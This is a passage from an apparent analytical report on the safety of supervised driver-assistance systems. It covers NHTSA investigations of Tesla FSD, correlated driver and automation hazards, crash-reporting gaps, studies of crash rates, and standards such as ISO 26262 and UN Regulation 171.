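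Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) sets out one argument for Tesla, that the jury held the driver mainly responsible and Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to punish. A group of states argues that the trial court should have applied Florida's cap on punitive damages, which is three times the compensation. A cap based on Tesla's own share of the compensation would be about $128 million and would reduce the award, but one based on the full compensation of about $129 million would be far more than the jury awarded.

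U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending and summarises the business group's own brief, filed in July, which opposes any legal duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". If the court agreed, and treated automatic road restrictions as such a feature, a manufacturer could face less legal pressure to add them before its competitors did. The jury's finding doesn't settle whether Tesla should have restricted the roads where Autopilot could be used, because the plaintiffs also criticised other aspects of Autopilot and how Tesla presented it.

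### Tesla's system in poor visibility

Geofencing restricts a system by location, so it can't account for changes in weather on a permitted road. Since 17 October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) handles poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The investigation initially covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles.

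On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. By then it had identified nine crashes, including the fatal one, and planned to examine six more recent incidents. Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that such an upgrade means the agency has found enough to suggest a safety problem may be real and significant. NHTSA can still close the case without finding a defect, or it can seek a recall.

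The investigation centres on what Tesla calls degradation detection, software that should recognise when the cameras can no longer see well enough and then warn the driver. Tesla introduced it in mid-2021, when the company began removing radar from its cars and relying on cameras alone. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software either missed common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact, according to the agency's notice upgrading the investigation, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Tesla's records showed further crashes with the same pattern, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

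Tesla began to develop an update to this software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla's own analysis was that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla also said in April 2025 that a new way of processing camera data, called direct photon counting, eliminates the effect of glare. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it still didn't know when Tesla had installed the update or on which cars.

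In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, sent to Tesla on 2 July 2026, NHTSA wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. It asked why a 2024 update had changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver watching a dim road could easily miss a silent yellow message on a screen.

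NHTSA also asked Tesla to state how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility after it first appears, to alert the driver, and to switch off. These intervals matter more than whether the system eventually detects the problem, because an alert one second before a crash may count as a detection in the manufacturer's records but leaves the driver almost no time to react.

Tesla had until 12 August to reply, and the engineering analysis remained unresolved in October. There is no reliable figure for how far the more than three million cars drove in fog, dust or glare, so the nine crashes among them do not give a failure rate for poor visibility. Even a complete reply would not provide that figure, because the agency requested monthly mileage for each driving mode but not by weather. The crash count may also be too low, because Tesla told investigators that gaps in its data and labelling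 had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently.

Public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, make it harder to argue that these cars had left their domain. NHTSA quotes Musk as writing that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post about its difficulties with fog, rain and direct sunlight. Tesla wrote that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions". If those statements describe the domain, the crashes happened inside it and count against Tesla's evidence that the system is safe. Otherwise, Tesla has encouraged customers to drive where that evidence doesn't apply.

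### Limitations and misbehaviours

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into FSD's behaviour in ordinary conditions, covering an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles (*Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025). The agency had reports of cars running red lights and driving against traffic during lane changes. Reuters (2025) counted 58 reports of violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries.

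In a December 2025 letter, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla that it would assess whether FSD can accurately detect and respond to traffic signals, signs and lane markings. La Opinión's *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares* (2026) reported that the inquiry was still among Tesla's regulatory concerns in October 2026.

Koopman distinguishes limitations, which drivers can foresee and handle, from misbehaviours, which they can't. He counts a limitation as a design defect, just like a misbehaviour, if ordinary drivers can't manage it.

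Poor visibility limits every camera. Drivers can recognize fog, but they can't see how badly glare has affected a camera, which may face the sun while their eyes are shaded. If the car gives no timely warning, drivers can neither tell nor predict when the camera will become unreliable. By Koopman's standard, the missing warning is then a defect rather than a limitation, even though the camera's weakness may be unavoidable.

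Driving through a red light is harder to classify. FSD normally stops at red lights, so its drivers are unlikely to be ready to brake. Once they realise that the car isn't slowing, they may have only a second or two before it enters the junction. A slower failure might be easy to correct, so the classification depends on the timing of each incident as well as on what the car did wrong.

A manufacturer can respond to poor visibility by restricting the conditions in which the feature works, but it can't do the same for red lights without banning the feature from roads that have them. That would remove much of what FSD is sold to do. If the reports are accurate, Tesla needs to make the automation better at obeying traffic signals, or show that supervising drivers reliably catch its mistakes.

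### Whether cars should enforce their own domains

Koopman argues that every Level 2 feature should not switch on outside its domain and should disengage gracefully if the car leaves that domain during a drive. He notes that investigators have attributed numerous severe crashes to drivers who left a feature on outside its domain. An advisory limit works only if the driver knows the rule, can tell when it applies and is willing to obey it. An enforced limit does not depend on the driver in these ways, but the car must be able to detect the domain's boundary.

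The case for geofencing is strongest for road type. The car can check its position against a map before the system switches on, while the driver is still steering, so a refusal doesn't create a dangerous handover. Geofencing would have kept Autopilot off the roads in Williston and Delray Beach. The lorries would still have pulled out, but the Tesla drivers would have had to steer for themselves and would probably have been watching the road. It would not have helped in San Antonio or Philadelphia, where both Fords were on approved highways.

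Enforcing the system's operating limits is riskier during a drive than before it starts. A car that switches the system off on entering fog gives control to a driver who can see very little and may not have been paying attention. At 65 mph, the car travels about 950 feet during a ten-second handover. It therefore has to detect the fog from at least that distance, or keep steering and slow down while it alerts the driver to take over. Switching off abruptly might comply with a rule against operating outside the design conditions but put the people in the car in more danger.

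A system that detects early that it is leaving its design conditions will also raise more false alarms. If it reacts to the first hint of haze, it will sometimes slow the car for a harmless shadow, which could surprise the driver behind, but if it waits for certainty, it may react too late. NHTSA asked Tesla whether its efforts to reduce unnecessary braking in apparent poor visibility had made the system miss more real cases. A manufacturer could reduce this conflict by making the car respond in stages, slowing down and increasing its following distance at the first sign of poor visibility, then asking the driver to take over if conditions get worse. The same cautious response would suit dirt on a lens, which can produce similar signs.

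A map may omit a newly built motorway, so the feature won't work there even though the road is suitable. An out-of-date map may permit hands-free driving where workers have since moved the lanes. Satellite positioning may place a car on a motorway when it is on a service road a few metres away. The car can reduce these errors by comparing the map with what its camera detects and keeping the feature off when the two disagree. A map can therefore help rule roads out, but it can't confirm that a road is suitable today.

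Strict limits also make the feature less useful. An owner who pays for automation may find that it rarely works on the daily commute, or switches off whenever it rains. Some will be annoyed enough to buy a less restrictive car. Manufacturers may respond by defining the domain as broadly as they can, and enforcement would then have little effect. The hands-required mode of BlueCruise comes close to this, because the speed limit it enforces is 113 mph.

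Keeping the feature off some roads probably reduces safety very little, because there is little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, and emergency braking can stay on. If a manufacturer showed that its supervised car crashed less often than a human driver on those roads, it would have the evidence it needed to extend the domain, and the restriction could be lifted.

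## How the hazards combine and what data from the road can show

A manufacturer that addresses each of the six hazards separately may still not have a safety case, because each safeguard depends on conditions that the other hazards can remove. When a car enters fog and prompts its driver to take over, the driver must be sober, alert and practised at driving. An alert that tells drivers to look back at the road helps only if they know what to do when they look up. Engineers usually test each safeguard under otherwise good conditions, so even sound results may not show how the car performs when several hazards occur together on a real road.

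The Philadelphia crash happened on such a night. The driver was impaired, speeding and probably using her phone, and the NTSB noted that these factors may have interacted. Drinking, speeding and using a phone at three in the morning are not independent, so multiplying their separate probabilities would greatly underestimate how often they occur together.

### A fleet whose risk is concentrated in a few miles

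In an imaginary fleet, drivers supervise well for 95% of their miles and miss an automation failure with probability 0.001. In the other 5%, they are drunk, distracted or facing a situation beyond their ability, and the probability is 0.5. The average miss probability is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 0.026. If the automation fails equally often everywhere, that 5% of miles accounts for about 96% of the risk.

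The automation may fail more often in the difficult miles because they include more fog, worn lane markings and dirty cameras. The table shows what happens over a million miles if it fails once in 10,000 ordinary miles and once in 1,000 difficult ones.

| | Ordinary miles | Difficult miles | Whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 950,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Automation failures | 95 | 50 | 145 |
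| Miss probability | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.026 (average per mile) |
| Harmful failures | 0.1 | 25 | 25.1 |

The true number of harmful failures is about 6.7 times the estimate from multiplying the two fleet averages (145 failures × 0.026 ≈ 3.8). The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Multiplying the averages is therefore correct only if the covariance is zero.

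The covariance can also be negative. Some drivers sit up and take hold of the wheel when heavy rain starts. If most did, multiplying the averages would overstate the risk. A manufacturer therefore has to measure how often failures coincide with inattention. One way is to calculate the miss probability per failure instead of per mile. In this fleet it is 25.1 ÷ 145, or about 17%, which gives the right total.

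The averages can also lead engineers to work on the wrong problem. Halving the failure rate in ordinary miles would remove nearly a third of all failures but prevent only about one harmful failure in 20 million miles. Halving it in the difficult miles would remove fewer failures but prevent half of the harm.

### Why the hazards tend to arrive together

Overtrust is the most plausible common cause of these hazards. A driver who believes the car can drive itself has little reason to read the manual, practise taking over or stay off unsuitable roads. The same belief makes drivers more tempted to use a phone and more annoyed by alerts. It may also persuade people to drive when they are unfit to. Koopman told Fortune (2026) it was obvious that people buy the technology planning to use it to get home drunk. If he is right, drivers engage automation unusually often on the trips when they are least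 able to supervise it.

A car's age and its owner's finances can link other hazards. The third owner of a ten-year-old car may have had no introduction to its automation, and may also put off replacing the tyres and choose the cheapest windscreen repair. At night, a tired or drunk driver may be relying on cameras that detect less in the dark. A single software update can change both how the car fails and how strictly it monitors the driver, and at first no one will have learned the new behaviour.

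Six hazards form 15 possible pairs, and each pair covers many situations, so nobody can test every combination. Engineers can use shared causes to choose which combinations to test. A test of a tired driver in an older car on a wet night would reveal more than a test of two hazards that rarely occur together.

### The combined argument

A safety case for the whole car has to connect its claims to the reasons for doubting them, which safety engineers call defeaters. It could take the following form.

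| Claim | Reason to doubt it | Evidence that would answer the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors are alert and able to respond in time | Trust grows with use, and some drivers drink or defeat the monitor | Gaze and response times of ordinary owners after a year or more, including owners who receive few alerts |
| Supervisors respond correctly | Owners get little training and lose practice | Takeovers by the same owners when new and two years later, in matched situations |
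| People can supervise the failures that occur | Worn cars and unsuitable roads produce failures that the designers did not study | Failure rates by road, weather and condition of the car, with the time each failure leaves to act |
| The risk is acceptable when the hazards coincide | Hazards share causes such as overtrust | Miss probability per failure, and tests of the most likely combinations |
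| All of this remains true after the sale | Owners, cars and software change | Measurements from the road, with limits that trigger action |

The first three rows contain the familiar claims about attention, competence and the failure profile. A manufacturer that supported only those claims could still have a flawed safety case if its evidence came from different groups of people. If attentive volunteers supply the data on gaze and skilled test drivers supply the data on takeovers, neither study shows what an inattentive, unpractised owner would do.

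*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy (2026)*, a paper on driving systems that learn from examples, similarly argues that a credible safety case for Tesla's FSD must evaluate the driver and the automation together. It says the evaluation must also have clearly defined baselines, separate outcomes by severity, and include leading indicators such as interventions and near misses.

### Indicators that warn before a crash

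A safety performance indicator is a measurement that shows whether a claim in the safety case is still true. If it crosses a set threshold, the claim has failed and somebody must act. Engineers may want to improve an ordinary performance figure, such as the average smoothness of braking, but a slight decline in it doesn't refute any claim.

The table gives one possible indicator for each hazard. The thresholds are illustrative.

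| Hazard | Indicator | Trigger for action |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified supervisors | Share of automated miles driven by people who have not passed the feature's quiz | Above 1% in a month: lock the feature until each driver passes |
| Loss of skill | Share of matched takeovers in which time to collision falls below two seconds | A quarter higher among two-year owners than new ones: require refresher practice |
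| Misuse | Share of automated time in which the driver has looked away for 10 of the last 30 seconds | Above 2%: make alerts start earlier |
| Evasion of driver monitoring | Share of cars that drive for 10 minutes with the driver's face or eyes hidden from the camera | Above 0.1%: investigate the method and block the feature when it occurs |
| Poor maintenance | Share of randomly sampled older cars with a camera misaligned beyond the tested limit | Above 0.5%: add a start-up check and offer calibration |
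| Driving outside the domain | Share of automated miles outside the domain | Above 0.1%: stop the feature from engaging in those conditions |

A real threshold should follow from the risk the safety case allows. If the imaginary fleet's manufacturer accepted one harmful failure per million miles, difficult miles could make up only about 0.18% of the total. At 5%, the fleet would have 25 times the accepted rate of harmful failures.

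All six indicators can be acceptable individually even if the hazards they measure are correlated. Suppose that drivers look away too much in 2% of automated miles, and that 5% of automated miles are in poor visibility. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide in 0.1% of miles. If they actually coincide in 1%, the combination is ten times as common as the separate figures would lead the manufacturer to expect. The manufacturer therefore needs to link its measurements trip by trip.

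Near misses and complaints can also provide warnings. When NHTSA investigated Ford's system, it searched Ford's records, its own crash reports and complaints from owners. It found 32 crashes and 2,004 reports of problems without a crash, covering the cars under investigation and comparable Fords. A company that looked only at crashes would have ignored more than 98% of those reports, although many of them may describe only an annoyance.

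### What the US crash reports leave out

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required manufacturers to report certain crashes involving driving automation. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current version. A company must report a crash within five days of learning about it if a Level 2 feature was on at any time in the 30 seconds before. This applies only to crashes that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.

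Earlier versions also covered Level 2 crashes in which a vehicle merely had to be towed away. NHTSA dropped that criterion in 2025 to focus on the reports most useful in its investigations. Consumer Reports objected that the government should strengthen the programme, not scale it back. A car can hit a barrier hard enough to need towing without setting off an airbag, and such crashes could reveal a fault before it kills anyone.

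A larger gap is that companies have to report only the crashes they learn about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash only through an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash roughly a month after it happened, when NTSB investigators asked about it. Both cars could send data to Ford over a mobile connection, but the data did not show whether the airbags had gone off.

The NTSB found that the number of Level 2 incidents reported varied widely between companies. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439, about 85% of the total, while Ford reported 35 and nine manufacturers reported fewer than ten each. In 83% of its reports, Tesla learned of the incident from the car, because its cars transmit crash data automatically. Level 2 equipment is also common outside Tesla. Among nine other major manufacturers, 54% of 2023 cars had lane centring.

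Tesla's total therefore can't show that its cars are more dangerous. If two companies each had 100 reportable crashes, but one detected 90 and the other 10, the company with better detection would appear nine times worse. Tesla's customers may also use their automation more, or the system may fail more often. It isn't possible to separate these explanations using the reports. NTSB concluded that the database probably does not reflect the full extent of Level 2 crashes or the factors behind them.

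Even when a crash is reported, important data may be missing. US rules for crash recorders don't require a car to store whether its Level 2 system was on, although some other jurisdictions require much more. In the two Ford crashes, the police and the NTSB needed Ford's help to establish that BlueCruise was engaged. The NTSB recommended that new Level 2 cars automatically notify their manufacturer of reportable crashes and record the system's status, alerts and faults.

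The order also collects no mileage, so nobody can turn its counts into crash rates for a safety case. NTSB asked NHTSA in 2017 to make manufacturers report the miles driven with automation on, but in 2026 NHTSA again declined to collect total mileage. It described the order as an early-warning mechanism, not a programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and said it could request mileage during an investigation. The order has been useful for early warning, since its Level 2 reports have informed numerous investigations.

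Without mileage data, researchers can still compare the kinds of crash that occur. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for automated driving systems designed to work without a driver's supervision, using the NHTSA reports and a national sample of police-reported crashes. This method can show, for example, that rear-end crashes make up a larger share of one group's crashes, but not which group crashes more often. The same method could test whether collisions with stopped vehicles make up an unusually large share of Level 2 cars' crashes, if companies detect different kinds of crash equally well.

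### Studies of crash rates

Independent researchers have studied whether cars with Level 2 features crash less than similar cars without them. In *Convenience or safety system?*, an IIHS study, Cicchino (2024) compared police-reported crashes in 17 US states with mileage estimated from odometer readings. She examined Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 and BMW and Mini models from 2013 to 2017. To isolate the effect of Level 2, she compared equipped cars with cars that had only crash avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking.

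Something other than Level 2 probably explains at least part of the lower crash rate among Nissan Rogues equipped with it. On motorways, these Rogues hit the vehicle in front 26% less often per mile than Rogues with emergency braking alone. On roads with limits of 35 mph or less, the difference was 43%, even though drivers would seldom use the system there. Buyers who paid for the option may have driven more carefully or on different roads.

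Lane-departure crashes followed the same pattern. The Rogues with Level 2 had 25% fewer of these crashes on motorways and 31% fewer on slow roads. The motorway difference was larger in the dark, which suggests some of the cars had better headlights. Among the BMWs, Level 2 was associated with 11% fewer lane-departure crashes on motorways, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 32% reduction to a 17% increase.

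Cicchino found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. She cites similar results from insurance claims for the same cars and from a study of GM's Super Cruise by Leslie and colleagues (2022), which found no meaningful difference in crash risk.

These studies don't prove that the effect is zero. Researchers knew which cars had the feature but not when drivers used it. According to figures Cicchino cites, 28% of cars with Super Cruise never used it, and drivers who did use it had it on for an average of 40% of their miles on eligible roads. If all the cars drove similar distances, the system was on for about 29% of those miles. Even if it halved the crash rate while it was on, the equipped cars would show a reduction of only about 14%, which would be hard to detect, as would an increase of the same size. The systems studied were also early designs.

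PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), a newer and much larger study, also found little added benefit from lane centring. It comes from a partnership between NHTSA and carmakers and covers 7.7 million vehicles in crashes from 2016 to 2023. Cars with lane departure warning and lane keeping, which steers briefly when the car drifts, had 5% fewer single-vehicle crashes in which they left the road. Cars that also had lane centring had 4% fewer. Emergency braking, by comparison, was associated with 49% fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead.

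Only the cars with lane centring showed a statistically significant reduction in fatal or serious road-departure crashes, of 12%. This is the most favourable result for lane centring, but its confidence interval ran from 0.9% to 21.2%. A result can also be statistically significant in one group and not in another even when there is no reliable difference between the groups.

PARTS had no mileage by feature, so it used quasi-induced exposure. It counted how often each group of cars was struck from behind, assuming that this depends on how much the cars are driven and not on their steering assistance. If one group has 95 road departures for every 1,000 times it is struck and another has 100, the method gives a 5% reduction. The comparison can go wrong when the groups drive on different roads, because road departures tend to happen in more rural areas with higher speed limits than rear-end strikes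 do. Like Cicchino, PARTS recorded whether cars had a feature, not whether drivers used it. It also did not establish that every car with lane centring combined it with speed control in a Level 2 system.

### What manufacturers' mileage figures compare

Manufacturers have usage data that independent researchers lack. Tesla has published the most prominent figures. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, Tesla reports about 5.1 million miles per major collision with FSD engaged, roughly seven times the US average of about 0.7 million.

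Much of that gap has nothing to do with FSD. Koopman points out in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the average US car is more than 12 years old and often lacks safety features that new cars have. In the motorway figures that Tesla published in November 2025, cars using FSD travelled 8.9 million miles per major collision, compared with 1.5 million for the US average and 5 million for manually driven Teslas with modern safety features. Cars using FSD therefore travelled 5.9 times as far per major collision as the US average, but only 1.8 times as far as those Teslas. Neither ratio accounts for where and when people use FSD.

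The baseline has other problems. Off the motorway, Teslas built before the company added active safety features travelled 776,000 miles per major collision, against 505,000 for the supposedly comparable US average, so Tesla's drivers, roads or counting methods must differ from the national ones even without automation. Tesla also divided the US average between motorways and other roads using proportions from its own manually driven fleet, because the government data had no directly comparable breakdown.

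Koopman lists several ways Tesla may count too few crashes. Tesla includes a crash only if FSD was on in the five seconds before it, whereas NHTSA uses 30 seconds. Tesla also leaves out crashes in which a car needed towing but no airbag or similar device went off, although the national baseline includes them. A very severe crash can also destroy the equipment that would have reported it. Outsiders can't check the totals because Tesla withholds relevant details from the public version of its reports to NHTSA.

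Tesla replies that the limitations could skew the US average in either direction, and that the most valid comparison is within its own fleet, where every car reports in the same way. This is a fair point, and Tesla has since published a more detailed version of that comparison in *Article 39*, a set of data supporting its application for approval in Europe. It compares North American cars using FSD with Teslas driven by hand with active safety features. Major collisions were 40% to 69% less frequent with FSD, depending on the type of road.

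Comparing highway and non-highway driving separately removes one source of bias, since 63% of FSD miles were on highways compared with 46% of manual miles. Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for weather, time of day, traffic or driving difficulty, and that the results do not show cause and effect.

For example, suppose cars have 1 crash per million miles in easy conditions and 4 in hard ones, with or without FSD. If 40% of manual miles but only 10% of FSD miles are in hard conditions, the manual rate is 2.2 crashes per million miles and the FSD rate is 1.3. FSD would appear to reduce crashes by 41% despite having no effect, which would match the smallest reduction Tesla reports. Even if drivers never used FSD in hard conditions, the apparent reduction would be 55%, so the largest reported reduction, 69%, would require a stronger bias or a real benefit.

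Koopman cites GM's statement that Super Cruise drivers had no at-fault crashes in 700 million hands-free miles. GM (2026) reports that the total distance had reached 1 billion miles by April 2026. The crash figure depends on how the company assigns fault. If neither the car nor its driver reacts to a hazard, an investigator may blame the driver for the resulting crash. A count of crashes that were the system's fault would then leave this one out, but a safety case must include it regardless of who was to blame.

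### How many miles without harm are enough

A record without harm can only put an upper limit on the rate of harm. If harmful events happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After n miles without an event, one can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

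To support a claim of no more than one event in a given distance, a manufacturer needs three times that distance without an event:

| Claimed maximum rate | Miles needed with no event | Miles needed with one event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100,000 miles | 300,000 | 474,000 |
| 1 per million miles | 3 million | 4.7 million |
| 1 per 100 million miles | 300 million | 474 million |

The last row is close to the US road death rate, a little over one per 100 million miles. Showing that a system is clearly safer than that would take even more driving.

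Tesla reports that its engineers drove more than 793,000 miles with FSD in eight European countries without a collision caused by the system's performance. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the rate of such collisions is one per 264,000 miles. The cars may well have been much safer than that, but this record alone can't show that they matched even the US average of one major collision per 700,000 miles. The drivers were also engineers, who are likely to supervise the system better than customers.

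A very large fleet can have the same difficulty once its miles are split by road type. Customers drove about 1.9 billion miles with the latest FSD hardware in North America in 2025, but only 82 million of these were on minor local roads. Even if nobody had died on those roads, the upper limit on the death rate would be about 3.7 per 100 million miles.

Past miles can suddenly become a poor guide to future ones after a software update or a change in customers, such as a free trial that brings in people who have never used the feature. A manufacturer can apply old evidence to new software only if it can show that the changes don't matter.

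### Whether a good crash rate is enough

Some people would judge supervised cars only by their injury rate. If these cars hurt fewer people per mile than ordinary cars, they argue, the hazards must be under control, because the rate already includes the harm caused by drunk drivers, worn tyres and defeated driver monitors. Human drivers kill tens of thousands of people a year in the United States alone, so keeping a safer car off the road until its maker has answered every theoretical doubt would lead to more deaths.

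Tesla's case for FSD in Europe relies partly on this reasoning. Tesla argues that FSD's safety does not depend on flawless performance, and that the collision rates reflect the automation, the driver monitoring and the driver's ability to take over working together. This combined system is the right one to measure. A convincing net collision rate would also be better evidence than a well-organised argument without outcome data, and a poor rate should defeat any safety case.

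A manufacturer can't know the death rate of a new system until customers have driven hundreds of millions of miles with it, and by then the company may have replaced the software several times. It therefore needs other evidence to justify the first sale and each major update.

A net rate also does not show who gets hurt. Suppose that over the same distance, ordinary cars kill 10 of their own occupants and 2 people outside, while supervised cars kill 5 occupants and 4 people outside. Total deaths fall from 12 to 9, but the risk to people outside, who had no say, doubles. A supporter of the net rate could answer that three fewer people die. Even so, the manufacturer would have to explain why it could not protect occupants without putting people outside in more danger.

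Koopman adds that regulators don't judge ordinary cars by net crash rates alone. A model with a good overall record can still face a recall if a specific malfunction creates an unreasonable risk. If a car's brakes sometimes failed, few people would excuse it because its excellent headlights prevented more crashes than the brake failures caused. Likewise, if a car drives through red lights, its maker should fix the fault even if the car's overall crash rate is low.

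The benefit may also come from something other than the automation, such as emergency braking, which works while a person drives. A Level 2 car can therefore have a better record than the average car even if its Level 2 feature makes it slightly more dangerous. The relevant comparison is with the same car on the same roads in the same conditions, with the feature off. Tesla, which has the most data, says it can't currently sort its fleet-wide records by weather, lighting or traffic, so it has not yet made that comparison.

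## What standards and regulators require manufacturers to show

What a manufacturer must prove about a supervised car depends largely on where it sells the car. In Europe, a public authority must approve a new model before it goes on sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and no federal standard covers Level 2 features. Manufacturers in both places also follow voluntary engineering standards, which influence the design long before a regulator sees the car.

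### ISO 26262 and the capable driver

ISO 26262 is the car industry's main standard for faults in electrical and electronic systems. Engineers list the ways a system could malfunction and rate the risk of each resulting hazard. Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid (2020), in *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety*, give the risk as:

R = F(f, C, S)

Here f is how often the hazardous event occurs, S is the severity of the harm, and C is controllability, or how well the driver or other people can avoid the harm. If drivers can easily control a hazard, the standard rates the risk lower and allows less rigorous development of the system.

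Controllability has four classes, from C0 to C3. Broadly, C1 means that at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, C2 means at least 90%, and C3 means fewer than 90%. Engineers combine this class with the other ratings to get a safety integrity level from A to D, where D is the most demanding. For a potentially fatal hazard in everyday driving, C1 leads to level B, C2 to level C and C3 to level D.

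The result can therefore depend on which drivers engineers consider. In the imaginary fleet described earlier, supervisors missed only 1 failure in 1,000 during ordinary miles but about 17% of all failures, because many failures happened when they were drunk, distracted or unable to handle the situation. For the same car, engineers would choose C1 and level B if they tested only alert drivers, but C3 and level D if they used the figure for the whole fleet.

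Monkhouse and colleagues explain that the method assumes the driver is part of the control loop and therefore always aware of the situation. This was reasonable for 1990s electronics such as fuel injection, because the driver was still steering. But the assumption can hide any hazard that makes a supervising driver slower or less skilled. The usual response to a fault, disabling the faulty function until it is repaired, also depends on a capable driver, and in a Level 2 car it may return the steering to someone looking at a phone.

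ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions, so it does not apply when every part works but the software fails to recognise a stopped lorry. ISO 21448 covers that case and foreseeable misuse. However, its preliminary 2019 version proposed the same risk ratings as ISO 26262, so engineers can misjudge controllability in the same way. They could avoid this by rating it in tests with ordinary owners who have used the feature for months.

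### UL 4600 and the life of the vehicle

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for the safety case itself. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) describes it as a set of best practices that prompts engineers with questions about what they have considered. The standard's topics include how the vehicle interacts with people, how its owner maintains it and how it changes over its life.

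The standard is for vehicles that drive without human intervention, so Level 2 cars fall outside its intended scope, though a manufacturer could still use the method voluntarily. The main claim in Wagner and Carlan's framework is that the "autonomous driver" is safe enough for its domain. For a Level 2 car, that claim would have to cover the automation and its human supervisor together.

UL 4600's approach to change would suit consumer cars. Wagner and Carlan argue that engineers should update the safety case after every safety-relevant change. If a safety performance indicator shows that a claim has failed, the company may have to ground the fleet while it finds the cause. The equivalent for a Level 2 manufacturer would be to switch the feature off remotely.

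International rules have a similar gap. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for driverless systems. *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) describes it as built around a safety case, but supervised cars come under a separate regulation.

### UN Regulation 171

The main international rule for supervised cars is the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which took effect in September 2024. The United States does not apply it, but 61 countries and other parties now do, according to *UN R171*, a page from the vehicle-rule tracker GlobalAutoRegs.

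An approval authority judges compliance by auditing the manufacturer's documents, testing the car on tracks and public roads, and reviewing data from cars in use. The car must always meet a requirement that says it "shall" do something. If it fails to meet one that says it "shall aim to" do something, the manufacturer can explain why and show that the car is still free of unreasonable risk.

The rules on driver monitoring are the most specific. The original text requires the car to monitor both the driver's hands and eyes. If a driver looks away and ignores every warning, the car must respond by these deadlines:

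- 5 seconds: a request to look at the road.
- 8 seconds: a stronger request that includes a sound or vibration.
- 13 seconds: an instruction to take over the driving.
- 18 seconds: the start of an automatic safe stop.

At 70 mph, a car travels more than a third of a mile in 18 seconds. Under the regulation, a glance as short as 0.2 seconds also counts as looking back at the road, the same figure Ford used. But manufacturers must have a strategy for repeated short glances, and Ford's system had none that worked in San Antonio. The manufacturer and the authority decide the details of that strategy.

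Manufacturers must take effective measures against foreseeable misuse and unauthorised changes to hardware or software. If the car begins a safe stop more than once because its driver is unresponsive, it must block the feature for the rest of the trip. The system's top speed cannot exceed the country's highest speed limit, so a cap like BlueCruise's 113 mph would be too high in almost every country. The text mentions drowsiness as something the car might check for but does not mention alcohol.

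The requirements for system boundaries are looser. The car must aim to detect when it has left the conditions it was designed for, then stop assisting in a controllable way. Manufacturers must list any boundary the car can't detect and justify why this is safe. For example, a company whose cameras can't recognise fog would have to justify this to the authority. However, the regulation defines unreasonable risk by comparison with manual driving inside the system's boundaries, which excludes some of the most dangerous miles, driven outside them.

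For maintenance, the car must detect faults such as a blocked or misaligned sensor. Manufacturers must allow for wear when they state the sensors' detection range, and explain how an inspector can check the system. These rules address several of the problems with older cars, but they don't require owners to have faults repaired.

Under the UNECE regulation, manufacturers must provide free, understandable information about what the system can do and must not mislead customers. UNECE acknowledges that the regulation sets no requirements for drivers and can't guarantee that they read or understand this information. It sees a need for better driver education but leaves this to others. The regulation doesn't require manufacturers to check whether owners lose skill.

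The audit covers misuse, modification and hazards that arise without a fault. The authority must also simulate the failure of at least one component, but the regulation does not allow it to test several component failures at once. A manufacturer could therefore pass without showing what happens when a camera and a brake sensor fail together.

UN Regulation 171 requires manufacturers, after approval, to report serious crashes they know about if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before the crash. The US crash-reporting order uses a 30-second window. The UN regulation also requires a yearly report of the distance driven with the system active, how often the system brought the car to a safe stop because the driver was unresponsive, and how often it shut down because of a fault or because it reached its operating limits. Authorities can use these figures to calculate rates per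 distance driven, which they can't do with the US reports.

### How the UN rules are changing

The first set of amendments, the 01 series, became binding in September 2025 (United Nations, 2025). It allows cars to start manoeuvres themselves and to omit some requests to hold the wheel (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R171*, 2024). A second set, adopted in June 2026, lets cars start manoeuvres on roads other than motorways too and strengthens driver monitoring. Countries had six months to object to the first set before it became binding. If the second set follows the same timetable, it can't take effect before late December 2026.

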